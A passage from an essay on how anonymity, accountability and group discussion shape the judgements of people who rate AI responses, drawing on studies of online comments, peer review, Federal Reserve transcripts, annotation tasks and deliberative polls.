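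None of these people were rating a chatbot's values, so I infer the rest from the four conditions. Much depends on what the developer tells its raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset of preferences from 3,603 annotators in five countries. Their instructions told them to rely only on their own opinions and said the data should not be traceable to any individual. Annotators who believed this had little reason to deceive anyone but themselves. For the InstructGPT contractors, whom OpenAI chose partly because they agreed with its researchers, all four conditions probably held even on dull questions.

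Political slant is probably the most sensitive thing that raters judge. Raters have some idea of what their colleagues or neighbours would approve of, and the campus experiment also used political material. The direction in which people misreport depends on who can see their answers, so the errors may partly cancel out in a national pool but not among annotators in one office.

The wording of the question matters when raters judge offensive jokes. Answering yes to "Did you find it funny?" can mean admitting something embarrassing, as it did for people in the Kenyan survey who were asked whether money had changed their vote. "Is this joke offensive?" is only about the joke. Raters will probably condemn more jokes when others can see their answers than they would in private. A developer could ask how other people in the rater's community would react, which wouldn't threaten the rater's self-image,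 but people often misjudge what their peers think.

Sexual content is probably a sensitive topic too. Coffman and colleagues found signs that people hid the truth on related questions even when they answered anonymously. A rater who enjoys explicit fiction can easily avoid embarrassment by choosing the more prudish answer.

Flattery is a different problem because much of its appeal comes from the rater's self-image. A rater may prefer the reply that praises their poem because they sincerely think the poem is good, and privacy won't change that. If colleagues were watching, the same rater might pick a more critical reply to look able to take criticism. The rater chooses what they enjoy when alone and what they want to be seen to value when watched, but neither reply may help them write better poems.

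Ratings of clarity and accuracy should be much less prone to misreporting, since observers usually don't care which of two explanations of photosynthesis a rater finds easier to follow. But a rater may call a baffling technical answer clear to avoid looking slow, or claim to have checked facts that they only skimmed. Accuracy ratings also become political when the facts are politically contested, as with vaccines or election results. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that AI annotators have social desirability biases too, so handing the sensitive questions to an AI judge would not avoid the problem.

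A single choice between two answers reveals little about a rater's politics, because the answers also differ in length, tone and detail. A long record of choices can reveal much more. For example, a conservative rater might pick the more conservative answer in 60% of political comparisons, where a neutral rater would pick it in 50%. One such pick is only 1.2 times as likely to come from the conservative rater as from the neutral one. But a record of 200 choices, 120 of them conservative, is about 56 times as likely to come from the conservative rater. Publishing ratings under a lasting pseudonym could therefore make raters cautious even about questions that would be harmless on their own.

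A developer can test its own raters for misreporting instead of relying on inference. It could show everyone the same pair of answers and tell a random half that the other panel members will see their choice. With about 400 raters in each half, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point shift. A list experiment would need about 2,800 people for the same chance. The test wouldn't detect self-flattery common to both halves, and the developer would have to be willing to show the choices as promised.

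## How anonymity changes behaviour online

Privacy can make people more honest, but it may also make them behave worse. In 1969 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo asked people to give electric shocks to other participants. Those who wore hoods and loose smocks gave longer shocks than those who wore their own clothes and a name tag, as Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012) recount in *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*. Psychologists disagree about whether anonymity also makes people behave worse online, though many people assume it does. Randi Zuckerberg, then Facebook's marketing director, said in 2011 that online anonymity had to go away because people behave a lot better under their real names.

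### Loosened restraint or stronger group norms

*The Online Disinhibition Effect* (Suler, 2004) proposes six reasons why people show less restraint online. Anonymity lets people separate what they do online from the rest of their lives, so they feel less responsible for it. Invisibility means they don't see the frown or hear the sigh that would make them stop, even when everyone knows each other's names. Delay lets them post something and leave before anybody replies, which a therapist quoted in the article calls an "emotional hit and run". People also imagine a voice and character for whoever they are writing to, treat online life as a game with its own rules, and can't see the dress and surroundings that signal authority.

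Suler calls the results toxic when people insult and threaten others, and benign when they admit fears or go out of their way to help a stranger. Research on candour supports the existence of benign results. *Online Discussions of Men's Mental Health on Reddit and YouTube*, a 2026 study of how men talk about vulnerability, cites evidence that people disclose more when they feel anonymous because they worry less about approval, and that throwaway accounts help Reddit users discuss suicidal feelings.

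*A Social Identity Model of Deindividuation Phenomena* (Reicher, Spears and Postmes, 1995) sets out a rival theory, in which people in a crowd start to think of themselves as members of a group and follow its standards instead of their own. Earlier psychologists thought that people in a crowd lose their sense of self and, with it, their standards. On the newer theory, hiding names and faces encourages people to identify with the group because it hides the differences between members. AURA Lab, at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, gives the example of an anonymous forum for sports fans, where posts become more uniformly partisan and more dismissive of rival supporters. In experiments in the early 1990s, Martin Lea and Russell Spears found that groups who talked by computer without seeing each other reached more extreme decisions, closer to the group's norms, than groups whose members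 were identifiable.

Both theories predict abuse on an anonymous forum where abuse is normal, so we can't use a hostile comment section to decide between them. They differ more clearly on whether anonymity makes people more alike. If it releases each person's suppressed impulses, some will become crueller and others kinder. If it strengthens the group's norms, people should converge, and in a cooperative group they should cooperate more. A 2025 experiment fits the second prediction. *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation* reports that people cooperated less when identities were disclosed in a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot.

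### Separating anonymity from invisibility

People online are usually nameless, out of sight and unable to make eye contact, all at the same time. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak separated these conditions in an experiment with 142 students at two Israeli institutions, who chatted online in pairs from different rooms. Some students gave their partner identifying details, some could see their partner from the side through a webcam, and some had close-up cameras that kept them in almost constant eye contact. The experiment had eight groups, one for each combination of the three conditions.

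Only the lack of eye contact had a significant effect on hostile language by itself. Anonymity, which the researchers had expected to have the strongest effect, made a significant difference only when combined with a lack of eye contact. According to Scientific American, students were twice as likely to be hostile when their partner couldn't see their eyes. Even anonymous pairs rarely made threats when their eyes were all that appeared on screen.

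With about 18 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of anonymity. It also tested a mild form of identification, since a chat partner who learns someone's details has little power over them afterwards. Still, the result weakens the case for requiring real names to restore restraint, since people who use their real names still can't see the face of the person they are insulting.

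### South Korea's real-name law

In 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify commenters' identities, in an attempt to restore restraint after several celebrity suicides that people linked to malicious comments. The law first covered sites with more than 300,000 daily visitors, and the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 in 2009. People called it the real-name law, but users could still comment under a pseudonym if they gave the site's operator their name and national identification number. The law therefore tested the effect of being traceable, not of being publicly named.

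*Identifying the Problem* (2009) judged South Korea's real-name system relatively ineffective against online libel, and Poynter (2012) reports the Korean communications regulator's finding that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%. Hackers also attacked the sites, presumably to steal the identity data now stored there. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law in August 2012. According to Lee's *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (2012), the judges reasoned that the law discouraged dissent by making people fear punishment. The court also struck down a separate rule for election periods in *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021).

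The general election of April 2012 allowed a comparison between news sites that verified users' identities and those that didn't, because the law was nearing its end and 21 of 26 sites had already stopped. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, checked 13,219 political comments from the 26 sites against a list of 651 swearwords and insults. On sites that still verified identities, 18.1% of comments contained at least one, compared with 11.5% on sites that had stopped.

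The same sites let people log in through a social network such as Facebook or Twitter, which put their profile picture beside each comment and linked it to their page. Of these comments, 10.7% contained abuse, compared with 17.0% of comments from people who used other accounts. Abuse was therefore less common when other readers could see who had written a comment, but not when only the site's operator could trace the writer.

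Neither comparison shows cause and effect. Only five sites still verified users, so one or two of them could account for much of the first gap. People also chose how to log in, and those planning to post abuse had good reason to avoid a social-network login that could identify them. Among people who wrote three comments or fewer, the type of account made no difference. The second gap came from more frequent commenters, including one without a social-network login who was abusive in 32 of 48 comments.

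### Named and angry in Germany

People are sometimes willing to post insults under their own names. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) examined 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions at openpetition.de, a German site. Signers had to give the organisers a name and address but could hide the name from the public, and 29.2% of commenters did. About a fifth of all comments contained at least one word from a list of 1,481 insults, swearwords and expressions of disgust.

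Among people who commented on petitions, those who showed their names were slightly more aggressive than those who hid them. The difference was about the same as if three in every hundred named commenters had added an insult to an otherwise clean comment. It was larger on petitions that were controversial or about a scandal, and among people who wrote about unfairness.

Rost and colleagues explain this by treating the insults as punishment. People who call a minister corrupt think they are defending a public standard, so they see nothing to be ashamed of. Using their real name makes the accusation more credible and wins them approval from others who agree. Suler's theory would predict more aggression from the anonymous commenters, as would a simple reading of the social identity model if anger was the norm on these petitions. The result fits better with a concern for reputation, though in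 this case aggression improved people's reputation among their fellow signers.

As in South Korea, people chose whether to show their names, and those with the harshest opinions may also have been the most willing to do so. But Lapidot-Lefler and Barak cite a study by Douglas and McGarty in which disclosing people's names or addresses made them more hostile than anonymous people. Real names restrain people only if they expect their audience to disapprove.

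### Lasting pseudonyms at the Huffington Post

A lasting pseudonym has effects of its own, distinct from those of using a real name or no name. Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, distinguish three features of an identity that people tend to treat as one. An identity is traceable if somebody can link it to a real person, durable if it is hard to discard and replace, and connected if the person's friends, family or employer can find out what they do under it. A rater's permanent worker number is durable and traceable but not connected.

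The Huffington Post, an American news site, changed its commenting rules twice in seven months, which let the researchers compare three sets of rules. They collected more than 45 million comments on over 50,000 articles.

| Period | Rule | Durable? | Connected? | Complexity of comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to December 2013 | Any username, easily replaced | No | No | Lowest |
| December 2013 to June 2014 | Any username, but verified through a Facebook account | Yes | Mostly not | Highest |
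| From June 2014 | Facebook name and picture | Yes | Yes | In between |

Complexity here is a score based on word counts. Long words and words such as "because" and "perhaps" raise it, while negations and words such as "absolutely" lower it. The score is a crude guide to whether someone is reasoning, since counting words doesn't distinguish good reasons from bad ones. Earlier work found that the score correlates strongly with human judgements of how well speakers justify their positions.

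The first change got rid of many fake accounts, which could have raised the average score without anyone writing differently. Moore and colleagues therefore followed 47,657 people who commented both before and after the change, and their scores still rose by 0.24. For comparison, speakers from government and opposition parties in the Swiss parliament differed by 0.32. In The Conversation, Moore writes that swearing also fell, even among people who stayed. Before the change, anyone whom moderators blocked could return a minute later under a new name. The change made bans harder to escape and gave people more reason to look after their usernames.

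Complexity fell again when comments began to appear under Facebook names. The researchers could follow only 8,805 people through this change, because they could match accounts only if someone had already been using their Facebook picture on the site. These people were already partly identifiable, so losing anonymity probably doesn't explain the fall. Moore and colleagues suggest that the audience changed. Depending on their settings, people's Facebook friends could now see their comments, and they may have written for those friends instead of arguing with strangers. The researchers call this speculative, but they cite a study in which people were 80% less likely to justify their opinions on Facebook than on news sites.

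Comments can be less complex without being ruder. A separate comparison they cite found that comments on the Washington Post's own site, which allowed anonymity, were less civil than those on its Facebook page. Real names may make people both more polite and less inclined to argue.

No other site served as a control, and the Huffington Post may have changed its moderation along with its rules. The number of people commenting also dropped sharply. Some of those who left were trolls with several accounts, but a developer that wants a cross-section of the public would need to know who else had left. The Asia Business Daily's *Can We Reduce 'Akple'?* describes a similar South Korean proposal, a 2021 bill that would have displayed every commenter's user ID, making people recognisable across their comments without publishing their names.

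### The habits of the place

People subject to a username rule also copy each other's behaviour. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reviews evidence that people who have just read toxic comments are more likely to write them, and that clear, enforced norms reduce the spread of harmful content. This would help explain why people who stayed at the Huffington Post swore less once the worst accounts had gone. Copying has limits, since users of misogynist forums on Reddit keep their distinctive way of writing when they visit unrelated forums.

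Another explanation is that some people are unpleasant everywhere. The Asia Business Daily's *Could Anonymous Users Cause Malicious Commenters?* reports a study that found only a weak link between hostility and the online setting. But personality tests don't easily identify unpleasant people. *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (2025) compared Reddit users' scores for "dark" traits with the toxicity of their comments and found no significant correlation. Users who admitted to writing uncivil comments did tend to write more toxic ones, so asking people directly worked better than testing their personality.

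### From comments to ratings

The findings about swearing have little direct bearing on ordinary preference data. An abusive comment needs a target and usually an audience, and a rater who privately chooses answer A over answer B has neither. It matters more whether anonymous raters are candid and careful.

The most relevant evidence on candour comes from surveys. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak describe experiments in which adding a photograph of the surveyor to an online questionnaire made people less willing to answer sensitive questions. Another study found no difference in what students disclosed to a web form and to an interviewer they could see. If the photograph result holds for ratings, a picture of the research team on the rating page could make raters somewhat less honest about sexual content or politics, even if the ratings carry no names.

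Carelessness is harder to judge from comment sections, because people comment when they have something to say, whereas many raters work through a queue for money. The rise in complexity at the Huffington Post suggests that a lasting pseudonym makes people put more thought into what they write. This could be because moderators could enforce bans or because regular readers could come to recognise a username. A worker number also lets a developer enforce bans, but raters who work alone have no regular readers, so they may gain less from a pseudonym than commenters did.

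The social identity model suggests that the group a rater identifies with could affect their ratings even in secret. A nurse who rates answers about assisted dying could judge them as a nurse, as a Catholic or as a contractor for an AI company, and might choose differently in each case. If the instructions open with "You are part of our safety team", many raters may try to choose as a member of that team would, even though nobody is watching. Collecting more ratings wouldn't average out this bias, because the raters would share it. The effect may be weak, since Lea and Spears studied groups whose members talked to each other. A developer could measure it by giving randomly chosen raters different introductions to the same task.

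Suler also argues that people don't reveal their true selves when nobody can identify them, an idea many defenders of anonymity rely on. In Suler's view, if a man is polite in person and vicious online, both are parts of him, and the restraint is as real as the anger. So even if a secret ballot reveals what Kuran calls a private preference, that preference shouldn't automatically influence a model more than a publicly stated one. A rater might laugh at a cruel joke alone and sincerely not want a chatbot to tell it to millions of people, which is another reason to ask raters what the model ought to do.

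Comment sections are a better guide to free-text feedback. A rater who explains a choice in writing can insult the developer's staff, the people the answer describes or, if others will read the explanation, fellow raters. The developer therefore has reason to care about tone as well as honesty, and lasting pseudonyms look promising. Assigning them would be safer than letting raters pick their own. *Hearing the patient voice for persistent pain intervention development* gave members of an online discussion forum codes such as WH37, because people who invent a username often choose something close to one they use elsewhere.

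Open public voting on a model's rules resembles the German petitions even more closely. People would take sides in front of others who cared about the result, and some would want credit for it. Requiring names could favour confident campaigners over people who are unsure or have something to lose. Allowing disposable accounts would recreate the conditions of the Huffington Post's first period and add the risk of organised manipulation. A verified pseudonym that lasts for the whole vote avoids both problems better than real names or disposable accounts do, though the best evidence for it comes from one American news site.

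## Whether having to justify a judgement improves it

Mill thought that merely expecting to explain a choice makes people think before they act. Psychologists have tested that idea since at least the 1970s. Philip Tetlock, who ran many of the experiments, concluded that it holds only in special circumstances. He told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that the useful ones need careful design.

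Tetlock's early experiments suggested that having to justify a judgement improves it. In a legal decision-making task, people who expected to justify their views remembered more of the evidence and stopped giving extra weight to whatever they had read first. In another experiment, accountability made people's predictions of how others had answered a personality test more accurate, and their confidence more realistic. But other researchers had found that accountability made people stubborn. Negotiators who must answer to the people they represent find it harder to compromise, and Fox and Staw found that decision makers were most likely to commit more resources to a failing policy when they had insecure jobs and a sceptical board of directors.

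*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews this research and describes when accountability helps. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it. It helps if they don't know what their audience thinks, and if they expect to be asked more about how they reached their judgement than about how it turned out. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. People who know the audience's views can save themselves effort by adopting them, and people who have already committed themselves to an opinion tend to look for reasons why they were right.

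### An experiment on three reactions

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested these reactions together. They asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They promised one group complete confidentiality and told the others they would have to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of those who had to justify themselves learned nothing about their partner's views, while others learned that the partner was consistently liberal or consistently conservative.

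Half the participants wrote down their private thoughts on each issue before marking their opinions on a scale, and the other half marked their opinions first. Coders scored the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who only called the death penalty barbaric scored 1. Someone who felt that some crimes deserve death but worried about executing the innocent scored 3. To score 5, people had to relate such considerations to each other, for example by saying when one should outweigh the other.

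| Expected partner | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, opinions marked first | Opinion, thoughts written first | Opinion, opinions marked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

(Opinions run from 1 to 7, and higher numbers are more liberal.)

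Among people who wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions, those writing for a partner with unknown views had the most complex thoughts, about half a point above the confidential group. Their opinions barely changed, so they weren't just moving to the middle of the scale. Those writing for a partner with known views shifted towards that partner, by 0.69 points if the partner was liberal and 0.43 if the partner was conservative. Among people who had already marked their opinions, accountability made thinking simpler, and they used the writing time to defend themselves.

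The researchers had expected people to adopt a partner's views almost automatically, but people did so only when they had time to write first, and the effect shrank once the analysis accounted for what they wrote. People seem to have imagined how their partner saw the issue and partly persuaded themselves. If raters do the same, letting them choose in private afterwards won't fully remove the audience's influence.

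The complexity score measures how people organise their thoughts, and a complex argument can still be wrong. The gain was also modest, since even the best group averaged well below the score for clearly recognising two sides. But the order of choice and reason matters a great deal for rating tasks, because a form that asks for the choice first puts accountable raters in the position of the people who wrote the simplest thoughts.

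### More thought, worse judgement

Even the right kind of accountability can make people less accurate. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, told 160 students that the average grade was about 3.0 and asked them to predict the grades of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some students also received facts that an earlier group had judged useless for predicting grades, such as how often Robert played tennis.

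Students who answered confidentially made predictions 0.58 points from the average when they knew only the study hours, and 0.32 points from it when they were also given irrelevant facts. For students who expected an interview about their impressions, the distance fell from 0.62 to 0.11, so the irrelevant facts led them to discard most of what they had rightly inferred from the study hours. They had tried to find meaning in every fact, and one took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality and therefore of poor grades.

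Accountable students also made better use of the extra facts when those facts were relevant. Accountability led people to use more information but didn't help them decide which information was worth using. Two chatbot answers differ in length, layout, tone and many other ways, most of them unrelated to whether the advice is sound. A rater who has to write a justification may rely on one of these irrelevant differences, such as neater headings.

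Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without reducing the total. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) explain this in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts, using a standard model of how people tell signals from noise. In a version for raters, with invented numbers, the perceived danger of an answer averages 0 for harmless answers and 1.5 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A rater who flags everything above 0.75 catches 77% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 23% of the harmless ones. If fear of blame lowers the threshold to 0, the rater catches 93% of the harmful answers but wrongly flags half of the harmless ones.

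A rater who merely flags more answers as harmful looks more responsible, and a supervisor who sees only the missed dangers will notice an improvement. But the rater is no better at telling harmful answers from harmless ones, and a model trained on these ratings would learn to refuse many reasonable requests.

### What later reviews changed

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. Researchers have most often found that accountable people take longer to decide, which suggests more effort but doesn't guarantee a better answer. Hall (2015) lists studies that link accountability to wasted resources, more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

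Results from working professionals are mixed as well. In research described by *Accountable Governance*, regulators judged a case with conflicting and incomplete information. The results suggest that accountability can improve their recall and stop them from giving too much weight to the latest evidence. *Do the Right Thing* studied advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information.

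Researchers have qualified the advice to hold people accountable for their reasoning instead of their results. The psychologist Janina Hoffmann suggests that accountability for reasoning helps only on tasks where people need to weigh and combine all the information. Tetlock and Mellers point out that both kinds of accountability can go wrong. When managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, they manipulated the timing of shipments. When employers check only the procedure, staff can focus on looking rigorous.

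Holding raters accountable for results usually means comparing their answers with an answer key or with other raters' answers. This works for factual questions, but on questions of value it gives raters a reason to predict what the majority or the developer will say. Tetlock's participants conformed when they knew the views of the people they had to answer to. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors were in a similar position, because the company had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers.

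### Signed peer review

Scientific journals have tested accountability on peer reviewers, whose work is similar to rating. Reviewers comment on a manuscript and recommend whether to publish it, traditionally without the authors learning who they are. Because reviewers give reasons whether or not they sign, trials of signed reviews isolate the effect of being named.

In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) sent 125 papers submitted to the BMJ, a medical journal, to two reviewers each. They asked one, chosen at random, to be identified to the authors and let the other stay anonymous. Editors who didn't know which was which scored the quality of the reviews from 1 to 5. Identified reviewers averaged 3.09 and anonymous ones 3.06, which could easily be chance. Identified reviewers recommended publication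 56% of the time and anonymous ones 47%, which could also be chance.

The clearest difference was in participation. When the journal asked reviewers to be identified, 35% declined, compared with 23% when it let them stay anonymous. The gap was only just statistically significant, and only nine of the 44 who declined in the identified group gave opposition to open review as their main reason. A developer that wants a cross-section of opinion can't replace the views of people who refuse as easily as a journal can replace a reviewer with another expert.

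In a later BMJ study, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted*, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) compared reviewers whose signed reports would go only to the author with reviewers whose signed reports might also appear online. Editors scored 471 reviews and again found almost no difference, with 3.40 for the reviews that might be posted and 3.36 for the others. Reviewers whose reports might be posted spent an average of 182 minutes on them, compared with 157 minutes for the other group. They recommended acceptance 62% of the time, compared with 57%, but this difference was not significant.

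More than half of the 1,039 people the journal approached for this trial declined before learning which group they would be in, so the trial can't show how many were avoiding publicity. The most common reason they gave was being too busy. Nobody who agreed to review withdrew when they learned that the report might go online. The researchers suspect that people willing to join such a trial were already careful reviewers, in which case publicity might affect a less willing group more.

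Other journals have had slightly better results. At the British Journal of Psychiatry, 76% of reviewers agreed to sign, and signed reports scored 5.5% higher, according to *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the randomised trials and found that identifying reviewers raised the quality of reviews by 0.14 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen identified review would be better than a randomly chosen anonymous one about 54% of the time. Identification also lowered the odds that reviewers recommended rejection by 44%, so if anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting half of all papers, identified ones would recommend rejecting about 36%. The effect on rejections varied widely between trials.

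None of these quality scores directly measures whether a reviewer was right. The BMJ's scale includes whether comments are constructive and backed by evidence, and a review full of mistakes could score well on it. An earlier trial tested accuracy by sending the same flawed paper to 221 reviewers, and the identified reviewers were no better at spotting its errors than the anonymous ones.

The 1999 trial also shows why it matters who judges the raters. Authors scored reviews that recommended rejection at 2.65 and the others at 3.20, although nobody had yet told them whether their papers were accepted. Editors' scores showed no such difference. A product team that reviewed raters' criticisms of its own model could easily mark down unfavourable ones in the same way, and raters would soon learn to be more lenient.

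### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, provides evidence about people who discuss a question before deciding. Most members had thought their meetings were private, but in 1993 they learned that staff had kept transcripts, and the committee agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Economists could then compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they expected their words to be published.

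Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* that members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals on interest rates after the Fed decided in 1993 to publish transcripts of their meetings. The change may not be due to this decision alone, because the Fed changed other practices around the same time and the reputation of its chairman, Alan Greenspan, was growing.

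Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) partly addressed this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. They used software to sort the words of each meeting into topics, then compared how newer and more experienced members changed. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them most. The newer members came better prepared and used more data when discussing the economy, but they engaged less in the policy debate and kept closer to Greenspan's topics. The researchers also measured how much members influenced what others said later, and concluded that the better preparation probably did more good than the conformity did harm.

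Both effects fit the laboratory results, because committee members had a reason to prepare and knew what their most powerful colleague wanted. Both occurred despite a five-year delay. Raters have less to gain than central bankers from a reputation for insight, since few economists will study their reasoning. Publicity would therefore probably do less to make raters prepare, but those who depended on a supervisor's approval would still feel pressure to conform.

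### Written reasons and discussion in annotation

Experiments on paid online workers, whose task is closer to the rater's job, suggest that asking for reasons can help even without an audience. For *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), Tyler McDonnell, Matthew Lease and colleagues collected more than 10,000 judgements of how well web pages matched a search. Workers who had to support their rating with a passage copied from the page gave more reliable judgements, and experienced workers needed almost no extra time. Copying a passage requires opening the page and looking at it, so the improvement may come more from reading than from wanting to appear reasonable.

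Workers can also learn from each other's reasons. In *MicroTalk* (2016), Ryan Drapeau, Lydia Chilton and colleagues had some workers justify their answers to a difficult language task, then asked others to reconsider after reading an argument for the opposite answer. This improved individual workers' accuracy by 20%. Sharing arguments can lead workers to the right answer even on questions that most people get wrong, where adding more votes only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

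In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Mike Schaekermann and colleagues let workers discuss their disagreements on one fairly objective task and one subjective task. Discussion could make answers more accurate, but it didn't settle every case. Whether workers came to agree depended on why they had disagreed and how well they discussed it. A developer should want two people to agree if they differ only because one overlooked a sentence, but pressing them to agree on how frank a chatbot should be with a dying patient would destroy the information the developer was paying for.

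The same caution applies to requiring written reasons. On a question of value, this might increase agreement only because tired workers choose whichever answer is quicker to defend.

Developers already collect reasons at scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chip maker Nvidia, required annotators to justify their preferences briefly. OpenAI's CoVal project goes further and collects people's written criteria. A short justification can show that the annotator read both answers, or expose a factual mistake. If someone prefers a piece of code because "it handles empty files", another programmer can run it to check. A justification can also show that an annotator misunderstood the task, for instance by rewarding a polite tone when the question was about accuracy.

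A justification can't show whether the stated reason produced the choice. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People missed most of the swaps, and many justified a choice they had never made. A sincere rater could likewise say they chose an answer for its accuracy when they were actually drawn to its flattery. Chatbots can also now write a plausible justification for either answer, so a well-written reason is weaker evidence of effort than it was when researchers ran the early crowd-work studies.

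### Getting the care without the conformity

A developer that wants raters to be careful should tell them, before they see any answers, that someone may ask about their reasoning. Raters should then note the main strength and weakness of each answer before choosing an answer. This order produced the most complex thinking in the 1989 experiment. Raters would have less reason to defend a first impression if they could change a choice later without explaining why or losing pay.

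The choice of reviewer matters just as much. Raters shouldn't know the reviewer's opinions, and the reviewer shouldn't decide whether raters keep their jobs or have a stake in how the model scores. Reviewers could be chosen at random from a varied pool and ask what the rater noticed, what they checked and what might have changed their mind. They wouldn't need to know the rater's name or review every judgement. If reviewers picked 2% of the prompts, an InstructGPT contractor who ranked answers to 825 prompts would have about 16 such conversations.

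Hiding the audience's views is harder for an AI company than for a psychologist, because any rater can read Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Even if the instructions are neutral, raters may guess which answer the company would like. An outside organisation could run the reviews and keep individual choices from the company until the work is finished, though raters would have to believe it was independent. For factual questions, raters need to know the standard in advance, and knowing it does little harm.

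Having to justify judgements doesn't necessarily make the work unpleasant. Accountable participants in the 1989 experiment felt more nervous than the others, but they also liked the experiment more and had more fun. That enjoyment may not last through hundreds of comparisons, so a developer should record how many raters drop out and which topics they were rating at the time.

A developer could test the arrangement by randomly assigning raters to give no reasons, reasons after choosing, reasons before choosing, or reasons before choosing with a possible review. Planting factual errors in some answers would show which group reads most carefully. To measure conformity, the developer could tell some of the raters who face review that their reviewer prefers cautious answers and others that their reviewer prefers frank ones, provided this is true. If these two groups choose differently on questions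 of value, raters are paying attention to the reviewer's opinions, and the size of the difference shows how much.

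## What group discussion does to opinions

Accountability experiments mostly study one person who expects to face an audience. People who discuss a question together also hear new facts and arguments and can tell which way the others lean, and either could change their minds. Deliberative polls offer some of the best evidence on how discussion affects opinions, because they measure the same people's opinions before and after it. Several recent ones have asked how AI should behave.

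### How a deliberative poll works

The polls on AI took place by video on an online platform developed at Stanford University. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, and Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the procedure:

1. A polling company surveys a large sample of the public and asks who would be willing to join a discussion.
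2. The organisers randomly assign the volunteers to the discussion or to a control group.
3. Participants receive the balanced briefing, with arguments for and against each proposal.
4. They meet in random groups of roughly 5 to 12. Software runs the queue of speakers, gives each one up to 45 seconds, nudges people who have stayed quiet, and intervenes if someone is uncivil.
5. Each group agrees on questions for the experts. Small-group discussions and expert panels alternate until the agenda is finished.
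6. Participants and the control group answer the original questions again.

The control group gets no briefing and joins no discussion. Organisers need it because opinions change anyway, as people follow the news or reconsider a question they have just answered. If support for a proposal rises by 1.0 points among participants and 0.4 in the control group, the event accounts for about 0.6.

This comparison can't show which part of the event mattered, since participants also read the briefing and heard the experts. To isolate the effect of discussion, organisers would need a third group that did both without talking to each other. People also drop out of the two groups at different rates. In Meta's 2023 poll on chatbots, 39% of those invited to the discussion took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. The people who spent a weekend in discussion may have differed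 from those who only completed surveys, even though the groups were originally assigned at random.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend in Texas discussing subjects such as taxes, health care and immigration for a poll called America in One Room. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (James Fishkin, Alice Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most, and that they disliked each other less.

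*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) combines 65 proposals from four polls of Americans, including nine on taxes and benefits from the 2019 event. After discussion, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and the standard deviation of opinions fell by about 0.13.

The smaller spread is weak evidence that discussion brings people together. In one of the control groups that Goyal and colleagues studied, the variance of opinions typically fell by about 7% without any discussion. If the standard deviation starts at 3 points, a 7% fall in variance lowers it by about 0.11, which is most of the change in the polls. The narrower gap between the parties is stronger evidence. Random fluctuations in people's answers largely cancel out in a party's average, so asking the questions again shouldn't by itself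 bring the two averages together.

### Four countries discuss chatbots

Meta, which makes AI models, held a poll on chatbots in October 2023 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy. The 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and another 1,108 people were in control groups. Participants in each country deliberated separately on the same 38 proposals, including how human-like a chatbot should be, whether it may offend people, and what it may remember about them.

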